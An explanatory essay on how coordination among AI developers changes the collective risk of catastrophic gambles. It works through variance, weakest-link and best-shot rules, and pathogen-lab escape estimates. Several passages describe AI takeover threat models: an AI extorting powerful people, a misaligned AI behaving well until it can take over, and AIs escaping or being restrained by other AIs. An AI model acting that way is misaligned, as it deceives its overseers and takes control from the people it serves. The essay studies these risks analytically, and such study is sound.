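# How coordination among AI developers changes the collective risk of their separate gambles

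## The question and the ideas it needs

Several companies, in more than one country, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that exceed people at most intellectual work. Each company decides for itself when to train a more capable system and when to release it. Some of these steps risk catastrophe, meaning an outcome that harms everyone and that nobody can undo, such as a lasting loss of human control over AI. A gamble is a step of this kind by one developer. The collective risk is the probability that the developers' gambles, taken together, end in catastrophe.

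Coordination is any arrangement under which developers decide together what they would otherwise decide alone, such as a treaty, a merger, or an informal understanding to wait. Most people first guess that coordination would lower the collective risk, and they may well be right. But people who agree on this give conflicting reasons, and they disagree about how coordination affects the variance of the outcome, which is how widely the possible results spread.

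### An exchange about variance

The disagreement is easiest to see in a short exchange between two commenters on an internet forum, under a post about business strategy. Investors call a startup "default-dead" if, on its current course, it will run out of money before it breaks even. The usual advice to such a company is to take bets with widely spread outcomes, because it is heading for bankruptcy anyway. FedEx is an extreme example. In its early days, after a lender had turned the company down, its founder reportedly took the last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which covered a $24,000 fuel bill and kept the company running for another week. A company on course for profit ("default-alive") should refuse bets that stake a large part of its value, even at good odds. The poster then asked whether humanity is default-dead or default-alive if nobody builds AI powerful enough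 to transform the world.

The first commenter answered that raising the variance takes good coordination. If several people at a company each gamble independently, the gambles average out and the overall variance goes down. For example, ten teams that each stake a tenth of the budget on a separate coin toss will usually finish near the middle, which is impossible if the company stakes the whole budget on one toss. AI developers who coordinate badly might end up in the same position as the ten teams. Each group would try to confine (or "box") a superhuman system and add improvised fixes to make it behave, with techniques that differ from group to group.

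The second commenter thought the opposite. Without coordination, somebody will quickly launch an attempt at a powerful AI that shares human values. Humanity wins if the attempt works and probably loses if it fails, so the possible outcomes are about as far apart as they could be. With coordination, everyone might be able to go slower, which would lower the risk and therefore, on this view, the variance.

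The first commenter replied that the coordination in question was on a single gamble, and described a bad bet. A developer who takes it has a 90% chance of losing control of its AI and a 10% chance of gaining the tools for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to take humanity off its dangerous course. Everybody can keep betting after a win, but a single loss ends the betting for everyone. If many developers take similar, independent bets at the same time, at least one of them will almost certainly lose control. Even with only three developers, the chance that none of them loses control is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

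The first two claims are about variance, but the reply, which was meant to defend the first claim, is about the probability of losing control. One of these quantities can rise while the other falls.

### The definitions

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. A fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, which anyone can check by rolling it a few thousand times and counting. Nobody can do this for the loss of control over AI, so its probability expresses how confident a person should be on the available evidence, and two well-informed people may give very different figures. The commenter chose the 90% in the bad bet to illustrate a point and did not base it on a measurement.

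The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A bet that wins $100 with probability 0.1 and loses $10 with probability 0.9 has an expected value of $10 minus $9, a gain of $1. Someone who could repeat the bet many times would do well to accept it, but someone who needs their last $10 for dinner might sensibly decline. A bet with a negative expected value can likewise be worth accepting. Blackjack ordinarily favours the house, so the expected value of the Las Vegas trip was probably negative, but $5,000 was nearly useless to a company that owed $24,000.

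Variance measures the spread of possible outcomes, which expected value leaves out. It is the expected squared distance of an outcome from the mean. A certain payment of $1 has a variance of zero. A coin toss that pays either nothing or $2 has the same expected value, but each result is $1 from the mean, so the variance is 1.

For a catastrophe that either happens or does not, the calculation is short. Score the outcome 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not, and let q be the probability that it happens. The mean is then q. With probability q the outcome lies at a distance of 1 − q from the mean, and with probability 1 − q it lies at a distance of q. The variance is therefore

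q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

At q = 0.5 this comes to 0.25, the highest value it can take. At q = 0.1 it is 0.09. At q = 0.9 it is also 0.09. So a person who learns only that the variance is 0.09 does not know whether catastrophe is unlikely or nearly assured. The second commenter's step from a lower risk to a lower variance needs an argument of its own, and so would any claim that low variance is good news. (How averaging bears on the dispute depends on whether the developers' results add up, as budgets do, or whether one bad result cancels all the others.)

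Poker players cope with enormous variance by playing a great many hands. The essay *our work is low skill expression*, which compares poker with the work of making AI safe, puts the point at which skill begins to show through luck at roughly a hundred thousand hands. Humanity goes through the emergence of powerful AI only once. Variance here therefore means the spread of ways a single history might go, as seen by someone who does not yet know which it will be, rather than the ups and downs of a long series. Expected value is also much less reassuring here than it is for a gambler with a large bankroll, because there are no later hands in which to recover a loss.

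The reply about the bad bet depends most on the idea of independence. Two gambles are independent when learning the outcome of one gives you no information about the other. The rolls of two dice are independent. If two newspapers reprint the same agency report, their accuracy is not independent, and comparing them won't reveal the agency's mistakes. The probabilities of independent gambles multiply, so two gambles that each fail with probability 0.1 both fail with probability 0.01. But if both developers rely on the same method, and a flaw in that method alone determines whether they fail, both fail with probability 0.1, which is ten times as likely. A fact, method or mistake that makes several gambles fail together is called a common cause.

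The one-in-a-thousand figure above is also correct only if the bets are independent. If a single common cause decided all three 90% bets, all three developers would escape one time in ten.

The last term is the hazard, the rate per month at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. It suits dangers that persist for as long as an activity continues, rather than those concentrated in a single moment. Adding up the hazard over the months gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11.3%. The probability is slightly below 12% because later months add risk only if catastrophe has not already occurred. Half the hazard for twice as long gives the same H and therefore the same probability, so slowing down reduces the probability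 only if the hazard falls by a larger factor than the time grows.

### What counts as a gamble

An AI developer gambles in this sense when it takes a step after which it might no longer be able to withdraw its system. Most of what a developer does is not a gamble. A new version of a chatbot, for example, may embarrass the company or harm some of its users, but the company can withdraw it.

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* offers one way to identify these gambles. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, and people in the field often worry that they will have to get it right on a first critical try, without a chance to learn from failures. The essay ties this phrase to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage" over humanity, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. On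 this account, a developer gambles when it creates such a system, or gives it room to act, in the belief that it won't use this ability. Earlier tests on weaker systems provide some evidence about whether it will, but they can't settle the question because those systems never had a chance to take over.

The essay distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage, two of which affect how one counts gambles. In the unilateral type, a single AI agent could take over without the cooperation of other AI agents. This fits the usual picture, in which one company takes a step and everyone lives with the result. In the coordination type, a set of AI agents could take over if they acted together, which fits that picture less well. If the agents come from four companies, for example, each release may look harmless by itself, and it becomes hard to say which of the four was the gamble. Treating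 the gambles as separate is therefore a simplification, but a useful one as long as the danger comes mainly from single steps by single developers.

Building such an AI is called a gamble, rather than an accident risk like that of a chemical plant, partly because developers see a prize. A chemical plant that does not explode makes chemicals, but an AI that far exceeds human ability and behaves well might cure diseases or, in the bad bet, give its owner the means to end the danger altogether. People who think the ordinary course of events is already disastrous will want a chance at such a prize even at poor odds, as the founder of FedEx did, while those who think humanity is doing tolerably well will not.

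People disagree about whether humanity would survive without transformative AI, and they also have different stakes in the answer. One participant in the same forum discussion put the probability that humanity survives for many millennia without it at 0.9, which would make humanity comfortably default-alive. Another suspected that humanity is default-alive while individual humans are default-dead, since each of them expects to die within decades. Someone who hopes that AI will abolish ageing, and who gives little weight to future generations, could accept a risk that looks absurd to someone concerned with the species as a whole. This is a reason to expect people to take the gamble even when they agree with their critics about the odds, though it does not make the gamble a good one.

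### What coordination can change

An agreement among developers can change the collective risk by changing the number of gambles, the probability that each one fails, or how correlated their failures are.

When the first commenter spoke of coordinating on one gamble, they had in mind reducing the number of gambles. The most direct way to do this would be to merge the projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a version of this idea found in some plans for AI governance, which is to centralise Western development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Forethought presented its comparison of one project with several as a rough note and had limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. A merger might not leave only one gamble, because a single project that trains one dangerous system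 after another takes many, and projects outside the West could still take their own. The number could also fall if people stopped looking for a single decisive action. Some writers on AI safety would rather see humanity change course through many smaller acts by many people and institutions, which would take more coordination but might require less extreme risks.

The second commenter argues that coordination could lower the probability that each gamble fails. If nobody has to hurry, a developer can test for longer, or wait for a better safety method, before it gambles. Lowering this probability can matter more than reducing the number of gambles. Three independent gambles that each fail with probability 0.05 produce at least one failure a little over 14% of the time, so three careful developers can be safer than one careless developer whose only gamble fails with probability 0.3. The reply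 about the bad bet left this possibility out because it assumed a 90% probability of failure for every developer, regardless of how much they coordinated. The second commenter gave no evidence on whether slower work would in fact be safer.

The degree to which the gambles fail together gets less attention than it should. Developers who cooperate tend to become more alike, because they share safety methods and may hire the same outside testers or adopt one standard for what counts as safe enough. When a good method spreads to everyone, any hidden flaw in it spreads too. This similarity can raise or lower the collective risk, depending on whether one failure is enough to cause catastrophe or one success is enough to prevent it.

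A real agreement would usually change all three quantities at once. A merger, for example, reduces the number of gambles, might slow the remaining ones, and commits everyone to a single method. It still helps to work out the quantities one at a time, starting with the number of gambles and how their outcomes combine. Until that is settled, we can't tell how a change in either of the other quantities would affect the total risk.

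## Count the gambles and decide how their outcomes combine

Suppose five developers each take the bad bet from the forum exchange, with a 90% chance of losing control of an AI and a 10% chance of gaining the means to end the danger. If the bets are independent, the collective risk could be 99.999%, 90% or 59%, depending on how one developer's result affects everyone else.

### One failure or one success

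If a single loss of control is a catastrophe for everybody, humanity escapes only when all the gambles turn out well. A gamble that fails with probability p turns out well with probability 1 − p. Since the gambles are independent, all n of them turn out well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the collective risk is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For five bets at 90% this comes to 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. Two gambles at 5% each carry a collective risk of 9.75%, and it takes fourteen to make catastrophe more likely than not. As long as the total stays small, n × p is a good approximation. If the gambles differ, the risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This can never be lower than the largest individual risk, so four careful developers can't bring the collective risk below that of a reckless fifth.

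One success could make up for all the failures if any developer who builds a powerful and well-behaved AI could use it to stop everyone else's failed systems before they do lasting harm. Catastrophe then requires every gamble to fail, which happens with probability pⁿ. For five gambles that each have a 90% chance of failing, that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Each extra developer now lowers the risk. One developer alone has a 10% chance of preventing catastrophe, and five have a 41% chance between them.

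The usual names for these cases come from economics. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared ways of combining separate contributions to a public good, something a whole community shares. Economists had traditionally added the contributions together. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides. If each farmer on a river builds the stretch of dyke along their own land, for example, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and everybody uses the best one. These rules apply to gambles if a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The smallest score is then 1 only if every gamble succeeds, and the largest is 0 only if every gamble fails, which gives the two formulas above.

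The vaccine example also explains why people with research backgrounds often like having many competing projects. The economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for parallel research efforts in 1961. When nobody can tell in advance which design will work, it can be worth trying several and dropping the poor ones later. Ten independent attempts that each have a 10% chance of success have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. A failed vaccine candidate wastes money and time, but other laboratories can carry on as before. The argument applies to AI only if a failed attempt is similarly harmless to the other projects, or if somebody can repair the damage.

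### When the first result settles the matter

There is another possibility, in which the first gamble to produce a result decides things for everyone. If it fails, the AI takes over and nobody else gets a turn. If it succeeds, the winner ends the danger and nobody else needs one. The collective risk is then p, whether there are two developers or two hundred, because only one gamble ever counts. For the bad bet it is 90%. (This assumes that the fastest developer is as careful as the rest. If the one who finishes first tends to be the one who skipped the tests, the relevant p is that developer's.)

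The first commenter's description of the bad bet fits this case better than the commenter seems to have noticed. The prize was the tools for a pivotal act, and a developer who really had them could use them to stop the betting. Disaster is nearly certain with many developers only if the winner acts too late, or not forcefully enough, to prevent the others from losing control. That may well be true when everyone bets at the same moment, but it is less plausible when the bets are years apart.

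The rules differ at every level of risk, as the figures for five independent gambles show:

| Risk of each gamble | One failure is enough | First result decides | One success is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 5% | 0.00003% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 90% | 59.0% |

If each developer is fairly safe, the collective risk could be more than one in five or about three in ten million, depending on the rule. If each developer's risk is 90%, the collective risks are closer together, but the chance of survival still ranges from one in 100,000 to about two in five.

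In practice many gambles will settle nothing. A developer trains a dangerous system, nothing terrible happens, and the system is useful but does not protect anyone from the next one. To allow for this, let c be the probability that a gamble ends in catastrophe and s the probability that it brings lasting protection. With the remaining probability, 1 − c − s, the developers carry on. If they carry on for as long as it takes, the chance that catastrophe comes before protection is

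c / (c + s).

With c at 5% and s at 20%, this is 20%. After five gambles it is about 15%, compared with 22.6% in the table, where the gambling could never end safely. If s is zero, catastrophe is eventually certain. Much of the disagreement about whether humanity should want more or fewer AI projects is about the size of s.

### Harms that add up

Some failures are bad without being catastrophic. Suppose each of five developers releases a system that has a 90% chance of doing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is 5 × 0.9 × $1 billion, or $4.5 billion. The chance that at least one system does damage is still 99.999%, but that probability matters much less here because nobody's failure ruins the others' work. Economists had assumed this simple sum for public goods, and it also applies to a company that divides its budget among ten teams.

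Even when outcomes add up, the total can be catastrophic if society can absorb only so many failures. Suppose there are five gambles and society can cope with two failures but not three. If each gamble has a 5% chance of failing, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.12%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is 99.1%. The weakest-link case, where one failure is enough for catastrophe, and the best-shot case, where every gamble must fail, are the two extremes. The ability to absorb a failure, for instance by shutting a system down quickly or rebuilding what it damaged, therefore deserves as much of a policymaker's attention as the number of developers.

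### What n counts

The number of gambles, n, is larger than the number of companies because companies gamble more than once. A developer that has trained one system capable of taking over will probably train a better one the next year. If five developers each take four such steps, n is 20, and a risk of 5% per step gives a collective risk of 64% in the weakest-link case. One merged project that took the same 20 steps with the same care would run the same risk. A merger reduces n only if the merged project takes fewer steps than the separate companies would have taken in total.

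That might well happen, because separate companies duplicate one another's work and have no shared procedure for deciding to stop. But counting the companies isn't enough to show that it will.

Shovelain and Turchin's draft paper *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (2018), which covers engineered viruses and unaligned AI among other dangers, counts each group's activity in each period as a separate gamble. In the simplest version of the model, each of n groups causes a catastrophe with probability p in any one period, so the collective risk over t periods is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ. If 100 groups each run a yearly risk of one in 100,000, their collective risk over a century is about 10%, even though each could truthfully tell a regulator that its own activity is extremely safe.

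The number of developers can also matter when their gambles would all turn out the same way. Suppose a step is fatal no matter who takes it, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. One developer alone would take the step 10% of the time. With five developers judging independently, at least one would take it 41% of the time. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises from differences in what people believe about a step, and it would exist even if nobody took the step twice. Anyone counting gambles should therefore ask how many people can start one without anyone else's consent, as well as how many gambles are planned.

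### The precedent of pathogen laboratories

Biologists have argued over a calculation of this sort for more than a decade. Some laboratories study potential pandemic pathogens, germs that do not currently circulate among people but could be both highly contagious and highly deadly. If a worker catches one without noticing and goes home, a pandemic might follow. One escape from any laboratory could be enough, so this is a weakest-link problem.

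In 2012, the biochemist Lynn Klotz and the journalist Edward Sylvester published an estimate, repeated in their HuffPost article *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, of an 80% chance that such a pathogen would escape from at least one of 42 laboratories within 12.8 years. That corresponds to a risk of only about 0.3% for each laboratory in each year, but 42 laboratories operating for 12.8 years add up to nearly 540 laboratory-years.

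Klotz and Sylvester (2014) set out the method in full in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*. American records for 2004 to 2010 listed four undetected or unreported infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Klotz and Sylvester then supposed that ten laboratories would each work for ten years on strains of bird flu that spread between mammals. The chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. The hazard formula gives the same answer, since a hundred laboratory-years at 0.002 make a cumulative hazard H of 0.2, and 1 − e^(−0.2) is 18%.

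Klotz and Sylvester also worked out a worst case. An official assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas had implied an escape risk of 2.4% a year, which raises the chance of at least one escape over the hundred laboratory-years to 91%. They multiplied this by a 30% chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic and arrived at 27%. On their own assumptions that is too low, because it treats "at least one escape" as a single escape. At 2.4% a year one should expect two or three escapes, each with its own 30% chance of starting a pandemic. Each laboratory-year is therefore a gamble with a 0.72% chance (0.024 × 0.3) of ending in a pandemic, and a hundred of them give a collective risk of about 51%.

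Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used the same four infections. They combined the 0.2% with estimates of 5% to 60% for the chance that an infection would spread around the world, and put the risk of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. At those rates, a hundred laboratory-years would carry a collective risk of 1% to 9.5%. They noted that their figures might be too high, partly because the laboratories that do this work take extra precautions, or too low, partly because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, whose infections are not among the four.

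The main objection came from Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory had made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he argued that one can learn little about a particular laboratory from an average over many. None of the four infections involved a virus, and his staff handled the flu virus inside airtight cabinets. He divided the risk of infection by ten for equipment and training, and reduced it further for vaccination and antiviral drugs. He then divided the chance of onward spread by a hundred because treated workers would shed less virus, by another hundred for quarantine, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years.

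Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), replied that no data supported the factors of ten and a hundred. They pointed out that many of the workers in the accident records had also been vaccinated, so Fouchier was counting the same protection twice. They also described three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which staff had taken dangerous material out of secure rooms, believing it was harmless. A mistake like that defeats the cabinets and the training at once, and quarantine can't help if nobody knows that anyone was exposed. Multiplying the safeguards' risk reductions together is correct only if the safeguards fail independently.

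Fouchier's estimate for one laboratory in one year is at least three million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The history of accidents makes his estimate hard to believe. SARS viruses alone have escaped from laboratories at least five times in twenty years, according to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*. The same article describes a 2016 study that the US government commissioned from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. It estimated that a worker in an American influenza or coronavirus laboratory would become infected once every three to eight and a half years, with roughly a 1 in 250 chance that the infection would lead to a pandemic. Yet Rocco Casagrande, who helped write the study, doubts that anyone can estimate the absolute risk from the existing data. Klotz disagrees, although he now regards his own 2012 results as out of date.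 A later, more modest estimate of his gives a 15.8% chance of an escape and about a 2.5% chance of a pandemic across 14 laboratories over five years. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) cite it as a starting point in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*.

None of these people disputed the formula, but they disagreed about p even though they had records of actual infections. People who estimate the risk from AI have no such records for catastrophes, and the systems change so much from year to year that an old accident rate might be of little use anyway. They can still adopt the practice of stating the unit. An AI company's risk estimate of 0.2% means little unless the company says whether it applies to each training run, each year or the whole programme.

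### The urn

Forethought's essay on merging the Western projects drew a long discussion in 2024 about which rule fits AI. One commenter adapted an image from Nick Bostrom's philosophy paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or useful, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. The commenter pictured an urn of possible AIs, some aligned and some not, with every project that builds a highly capable AI drawing a ball. More projects mean more draws, and so a higher chance that somebody draws a misaligned AI.

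This restates the weakest-link formula, which assumes that one bad draw is enough. The commenter defended that assumption by arguing that attack is easier than defence. If one group tried to destroy humanity and another with equal resources tried to protect it, the commenter expected the destroyers to win. People die easily and stay dead, which may not be true of AIs. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons seem to favour the attacker. Terrorists often succeed, and by the commenter's count 8% of US presidents have been assassinated in office.

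The last two examples show only that a determined attacker can sometimes kill a particular person or group, which is far from defeating everyone. The commenter admitted that killing all of humanity with current technology would be hard, but thought that an AI might not have to, because it could threaten a few powerful people or their families until they handed over control. So the premise depends heavily on how well extortion would work against governments that have powerful AIs of their own, and nobody has much evidence about that.

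On this view, one success gives little protection against later failures. If one project draws an aligned AI and another draws a misaligned one three months later, the aligned system has not had time to make the world safe. The commenter thought some defences would work, such as destroying or controlling the most advanced computing hardware, or a worldwide treaty against building advanced AI, all of which stop other people from drawing. In the terms used above, s is close to zero unless the winner can stop further draws. The commenter therefore wanted as few draws as possible, with a careful inspection after each. Any aligned AI would work on alignment research to improve the contents of the urn before the next draw.

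The same commenter applied the formula to theft. Suppose a hacker has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single merged project. Three separate projects with different security measures would give attackers three chances, but they would have to divide their efforts, so the commenter lowered each chance to 33%. The probability of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. The commenter acknowledged inventing these numbers, and the conclusion depends on them. If dividing the effort by three also divided each chance of success by three, to just under 17%, the probability of at least one theft would be 42%, lower than for the merged project. The break-even point is about 21% per project, so three projects are worse than one only if dividing their efforts reduces attackers' chance against each target by less than about three-fifths. Theft also adds to n, since whoever steals a model can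 then take gambles with it.

### One good developer

One of the essay's writers replied that a single responsible developer might make all the projects safer. It could find a reliable method of alignment and share it. It could produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads AIs to seek power against their makers' wishes. Or it could work out safety practices that its competitors could feasibly copy, leaving them no excuse not to. The writer thought humanity would be better off with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with one project that had a two-in-five chance of solving it.

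The two rules lead to opposite conclusions about this comparison. With one project, the risk of failure is 60% under either rule. With five projects of which three have failed, catastrophe is certain if one failure is enough to cause it, and humanity is safe if one success is enough to prevent it.

But the reply holds without the best-shot rule. Other developers can use a shared method before they gamble, which lowers their p, so sharing can help even where a single failure would be fatal to everyone. Suppose five developers each face a 30% risk, and one failure is enough for catastrophe. The collective risk is 83%. If one developer discovers and shares a method that cuts each developer's risk to 2%, and all five use it, the collective risk drops to just under 10%. If one refuses to use it, the collective risk is 35%, most of which comes from that developer. Finding a method can therefore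 be a best-shot problem even though using it is still a weakest-link problem. In that case, several projects may be better than one at the research stage, provided the results arrive in time and everyone adopts them.

The commenter doubted that they would. A company that shares its alignment method gives away valuable intellectual property, and the commenter thought the companies had lately shared little safety research relevant to their products. If each contribution did happen, the commenter estimated, the shared alignment method would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the catastrophic risk, the experimental evidence 30% and the safety practices 20%. Convincing evidence might only cause a delay of one to three years, unless a government used it to impose controls on everyone.

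They also disagreed about whether a developer could profit from proving that its AI was aligned. The commenter guessed that fewer than 500 people would be able to check such a proof, and compared its appeal to that of ethical labels, which affect shoppers only slightly. The essayist replied that customers gain nothing personally from an ethical label but would gain from an AI that does what they want, and that people who can't check the proof could rely on a regulator, as most already do for aircraft safety. This seems right about customers who can tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one, but a misaligned AI that behaves well until it has a chance to take over would please its customers too.

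The writer concluded that the answer changes over time. At the capabilities of 2024 and for a few years after, one good developer could do more good than one bad developer could do harm. This might easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons capable of ending the world. The commenter became somewhat more hopeful about experimental evidence but did not accept the conclusion. If the writer is right, a single value of n is misleading. Having many projects could be useful while failures are still survivable, but could become dangerous once they are not, so the effect of a plan to reduce their number would depend heavily on its timing.

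### AIs that restrain one another

Another participant in the discussion was more worried about one misaligned AI with no rivals than about a misaligned AI among powerful aligned ones, which might restrain it. The essay *“Redundant” AI alignment* models this idea. It optimistically assumes that people already know how to align an AI, and examines whether many copies, each acting for a different person, could control any copy that goes wrong.

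Each of n AIs has a capability drawn at random from the same distribution and some probability p of going out of control. Catastrophe occurs if an AI goes out of control and its capability exceeds the combined power of the others to restrain it, so the risk depends on how well the others cooperate. If they cannot cooperate at all, only the most capable AI can escape, and the risk is the probability that it goes out of control. If p is constant, that risk is p for any n, as in the case where the first result decides. If more capable AIs are more likely to go out of control, adding AIs raises the risk, because the best of a larger group tends to be more capable.

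If the AIs cooperate perfectly, their capabilities add up, and an escaping AI has to outmatch all the others together. With capabilities spread evenly over a range, escape soon becomes almost impossible as n grows. The model also covers intermediate cases, using a penalty for collaboration and a factor a that multiplies the restrainers' strength. When a is below 1, escaping is easier than capturing. As a approaches zero, no AI can restrain another, any single failure is enough, and the risk returns to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The urn argument and the opposing view correspond to different values of a.

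The essay's rough estimate assumes that p averages 5%, that cooperation has some downside, and that escape is probably easier than capture. While the AIs are still fairly similar in capability, having ten of them keeps the risk at or below 15% with 95% confidence, and having two hundred lowers it to 1% or less. But if each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, the leaders pull further ahead. Once the gaps are wide, a risk above 10% remains quite likely even with two hundred AIs. These figures are based on guesses about the inputs, and the model leaves out the possibility that AIs that go wrong might help one another escape. Still, they suggest that the risk depends on the AIs' relative capabilities as well as their number, since two hundred weak systems may be unable to hold back a strong one.

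## Work out when averaging gambles lowers the risk

Investors spread their money over many companies because good and bad results partly cancel. One of the two forum commenters expected the results of AI developers' separate gambles to cancel in the same way, and concluded that a lack of coordination lowers the variance. If the harms add up, the total becomes more predictable as the number of gambles grows. But this helps only if society can survive the total harm, and good results from other gambles can't offset a single failure that kills everybody.

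### Harms that add up

Take n gambles of the same size, each with variance σ² (sigma squared). Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the results of any two of them, which is 0 for independent gambles and 1 for gambles that always turn out alike. The variance of their average result is

(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula follows from the variance of the total. Each of the n gambles contributes σ² to that variance. Each gamble also pairs with n − 1 others, and each pairing contributes ρσ², because results that move together push the total further from its mean. The variance of the total is therefore nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². The average is the total divided by n, so its variance is the total's variance divided by n².

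Suppose a company bets its budget on coin tosses that return either nothing or double the stake. Measured in budgets, a single toss for the whole amount has a variance of 1. Ten independent tosses for a tenth each have a variance of 0.1. If each pair of tosses has a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the ten is 0.28, and even a thousand tosses would reduce it only to about 0.201. As the number of tosses grows, the variance approaches ρσ², the correlation times the variance of a single full-budget toss, but never falls below it. Here that limit is 0.2. AI developers use many of the same methods, so the correlation between their gambles is unlikely to be zero.

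Averaging doesn't change the expected result. The five independent systems from the earlier example, each with a 90% chance of doing $1 billion in damage, have the same expected damage ($4.5 billion) as one system with a 90% chance of doing $5 billion. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance, or the typical distance from the mean) is about $0.67 billion for the five systems and $1.5 billion for the one. Splitting the gamble makes damage close to $4.5 billion more likely, which is undesirable if that is more than anyone can repair.

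For the society that can cope with two failures but not three, five separate gambles with a 5% risk each end in catastrophe 0.12% of the time, compared with 5% for one large gamble equal to all five combined. At a 90% risk, the separate gambles end in catastrophe 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for the large one. So splitting helps when the expected number of failures is well below what the society can cope with, and hurts when it is well above. At a 50% risk, splitting makes no difference in this example.

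### A catastrophe that happens or does not

If one failure is enough for catastrophe, the outcome for the world is binary. Its variance is q(1 − q), where q is the collective risk 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding gambles no longer lowers the risk by averaging.

| Independent gambles | Collective risk if p = 5% | Variance if p = 5% | Collective risk if p = 90% | Variance if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 90% | 0.09 |
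| 5 | 23% | 0.18 | 99.999% | 0.00001 |
| 14 | 51% | 0.25 | almost 100% | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 60 | 95% | 0.04 | almost 100% | 10⁻⁶⁰ |

When each gamble has a 5% risk, the variance rises until the collective risk reaches one half, at about the fourteenth gamble, and then falls. Sixty gambles have a slightly lower variance than one, even though catastrophe is nineteen times as likely. When each gamble has a 90% risk, the first gamble already puts the collective risk above one half, so every extra one lowers the variance.

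This settles the dispute on the forum. The commenter who expected separate gambles to lower the variance was right about the bets that commenter had in mind, which each have a 90% chance of catastrophe. Three developers who take that bet have a variance of 0.001, compared with 0.09 for one developer, but only because they're almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The other commenter, who thought a lack of coordination raises the variance, would be right about fairly safe gambles. Five developers with a 5% risk each have a variance of 0.18, compared with 0.05 for one. Both commenters wanted coordination, and the good reason for it in both cases is that it could lower q.

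The other commenter also expected that going slower would lower the risk "and therefore" the variance. That doesn't follow, because a policy that steadily lowers the risk can raise the variance for years before lowering it. If slower work cut the risk of a single bad bet from 90% to 50%, the variance would rise from 0.09 to 0.25. A further cut to 10% would bring it back to 0.09.

In the 90% case, averaging does make the share of developers who fail highly predictable, which may explain why the original claim sounded plausible. If sixty developers take the bad bet independently, the number who lose control will usually be within five of 54. But that predictability doesn't help when one failure is fatal, because 54 failures are then as bad as 60.

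Under the best-shot rule, where one success protects everyone, variance is misleading in the opposite direction. Five bad bets leave the world considerably safer than one does, with a collective risk of 59%, but their variance is 0.24, more than twice that of a single bet.

Averaging how careful the developers are is the one kind of averaging that does help when a single failure is fatal. Five developers who each take a 15% risk have a collective risk of 56%. If four of them take a 5% risk and the fifth takes a 55% risk, the mean is still 15%, but the collective risk is 63%. Some people therefore favour spreading control of each AI company among more decision-makers, because they suspect that a single owner's choices vary more. The effect is small when all the risks are low. Four developers at 1% and one at 21% have a collective risk of 24%, compared with 23% if all five are at 5%.

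### Samuelson's lunch bet

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some lunch companions a bet in which they would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept if Samuelson let him make a hundred such bets. Samuelson called this a fallacy of large numbers in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963).

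Taking a hundred bets instead of one makes the colleague's average result per bet more certain but his total winnings less certain. Each bet is worth $50 on average, so a hundred are worth $5,000, and he would lose money overall only if he won fewer than 34 tosses, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. But his worst possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000, and the standard deviation of his total winnings grows from $150 to $1,500.

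Economists usually model a choice like this by assigning each level of wealth a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and assuming that the person picks the option with the highest expected utility. An extra dollar typically adds less utility the more dollars a person has, which is why people may refuse a bet that favours them in dollars. For a series of bets, the utility has to apply to the final total. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) shows that adding up the utilities of the separate bets gives wrong answers for a long series.

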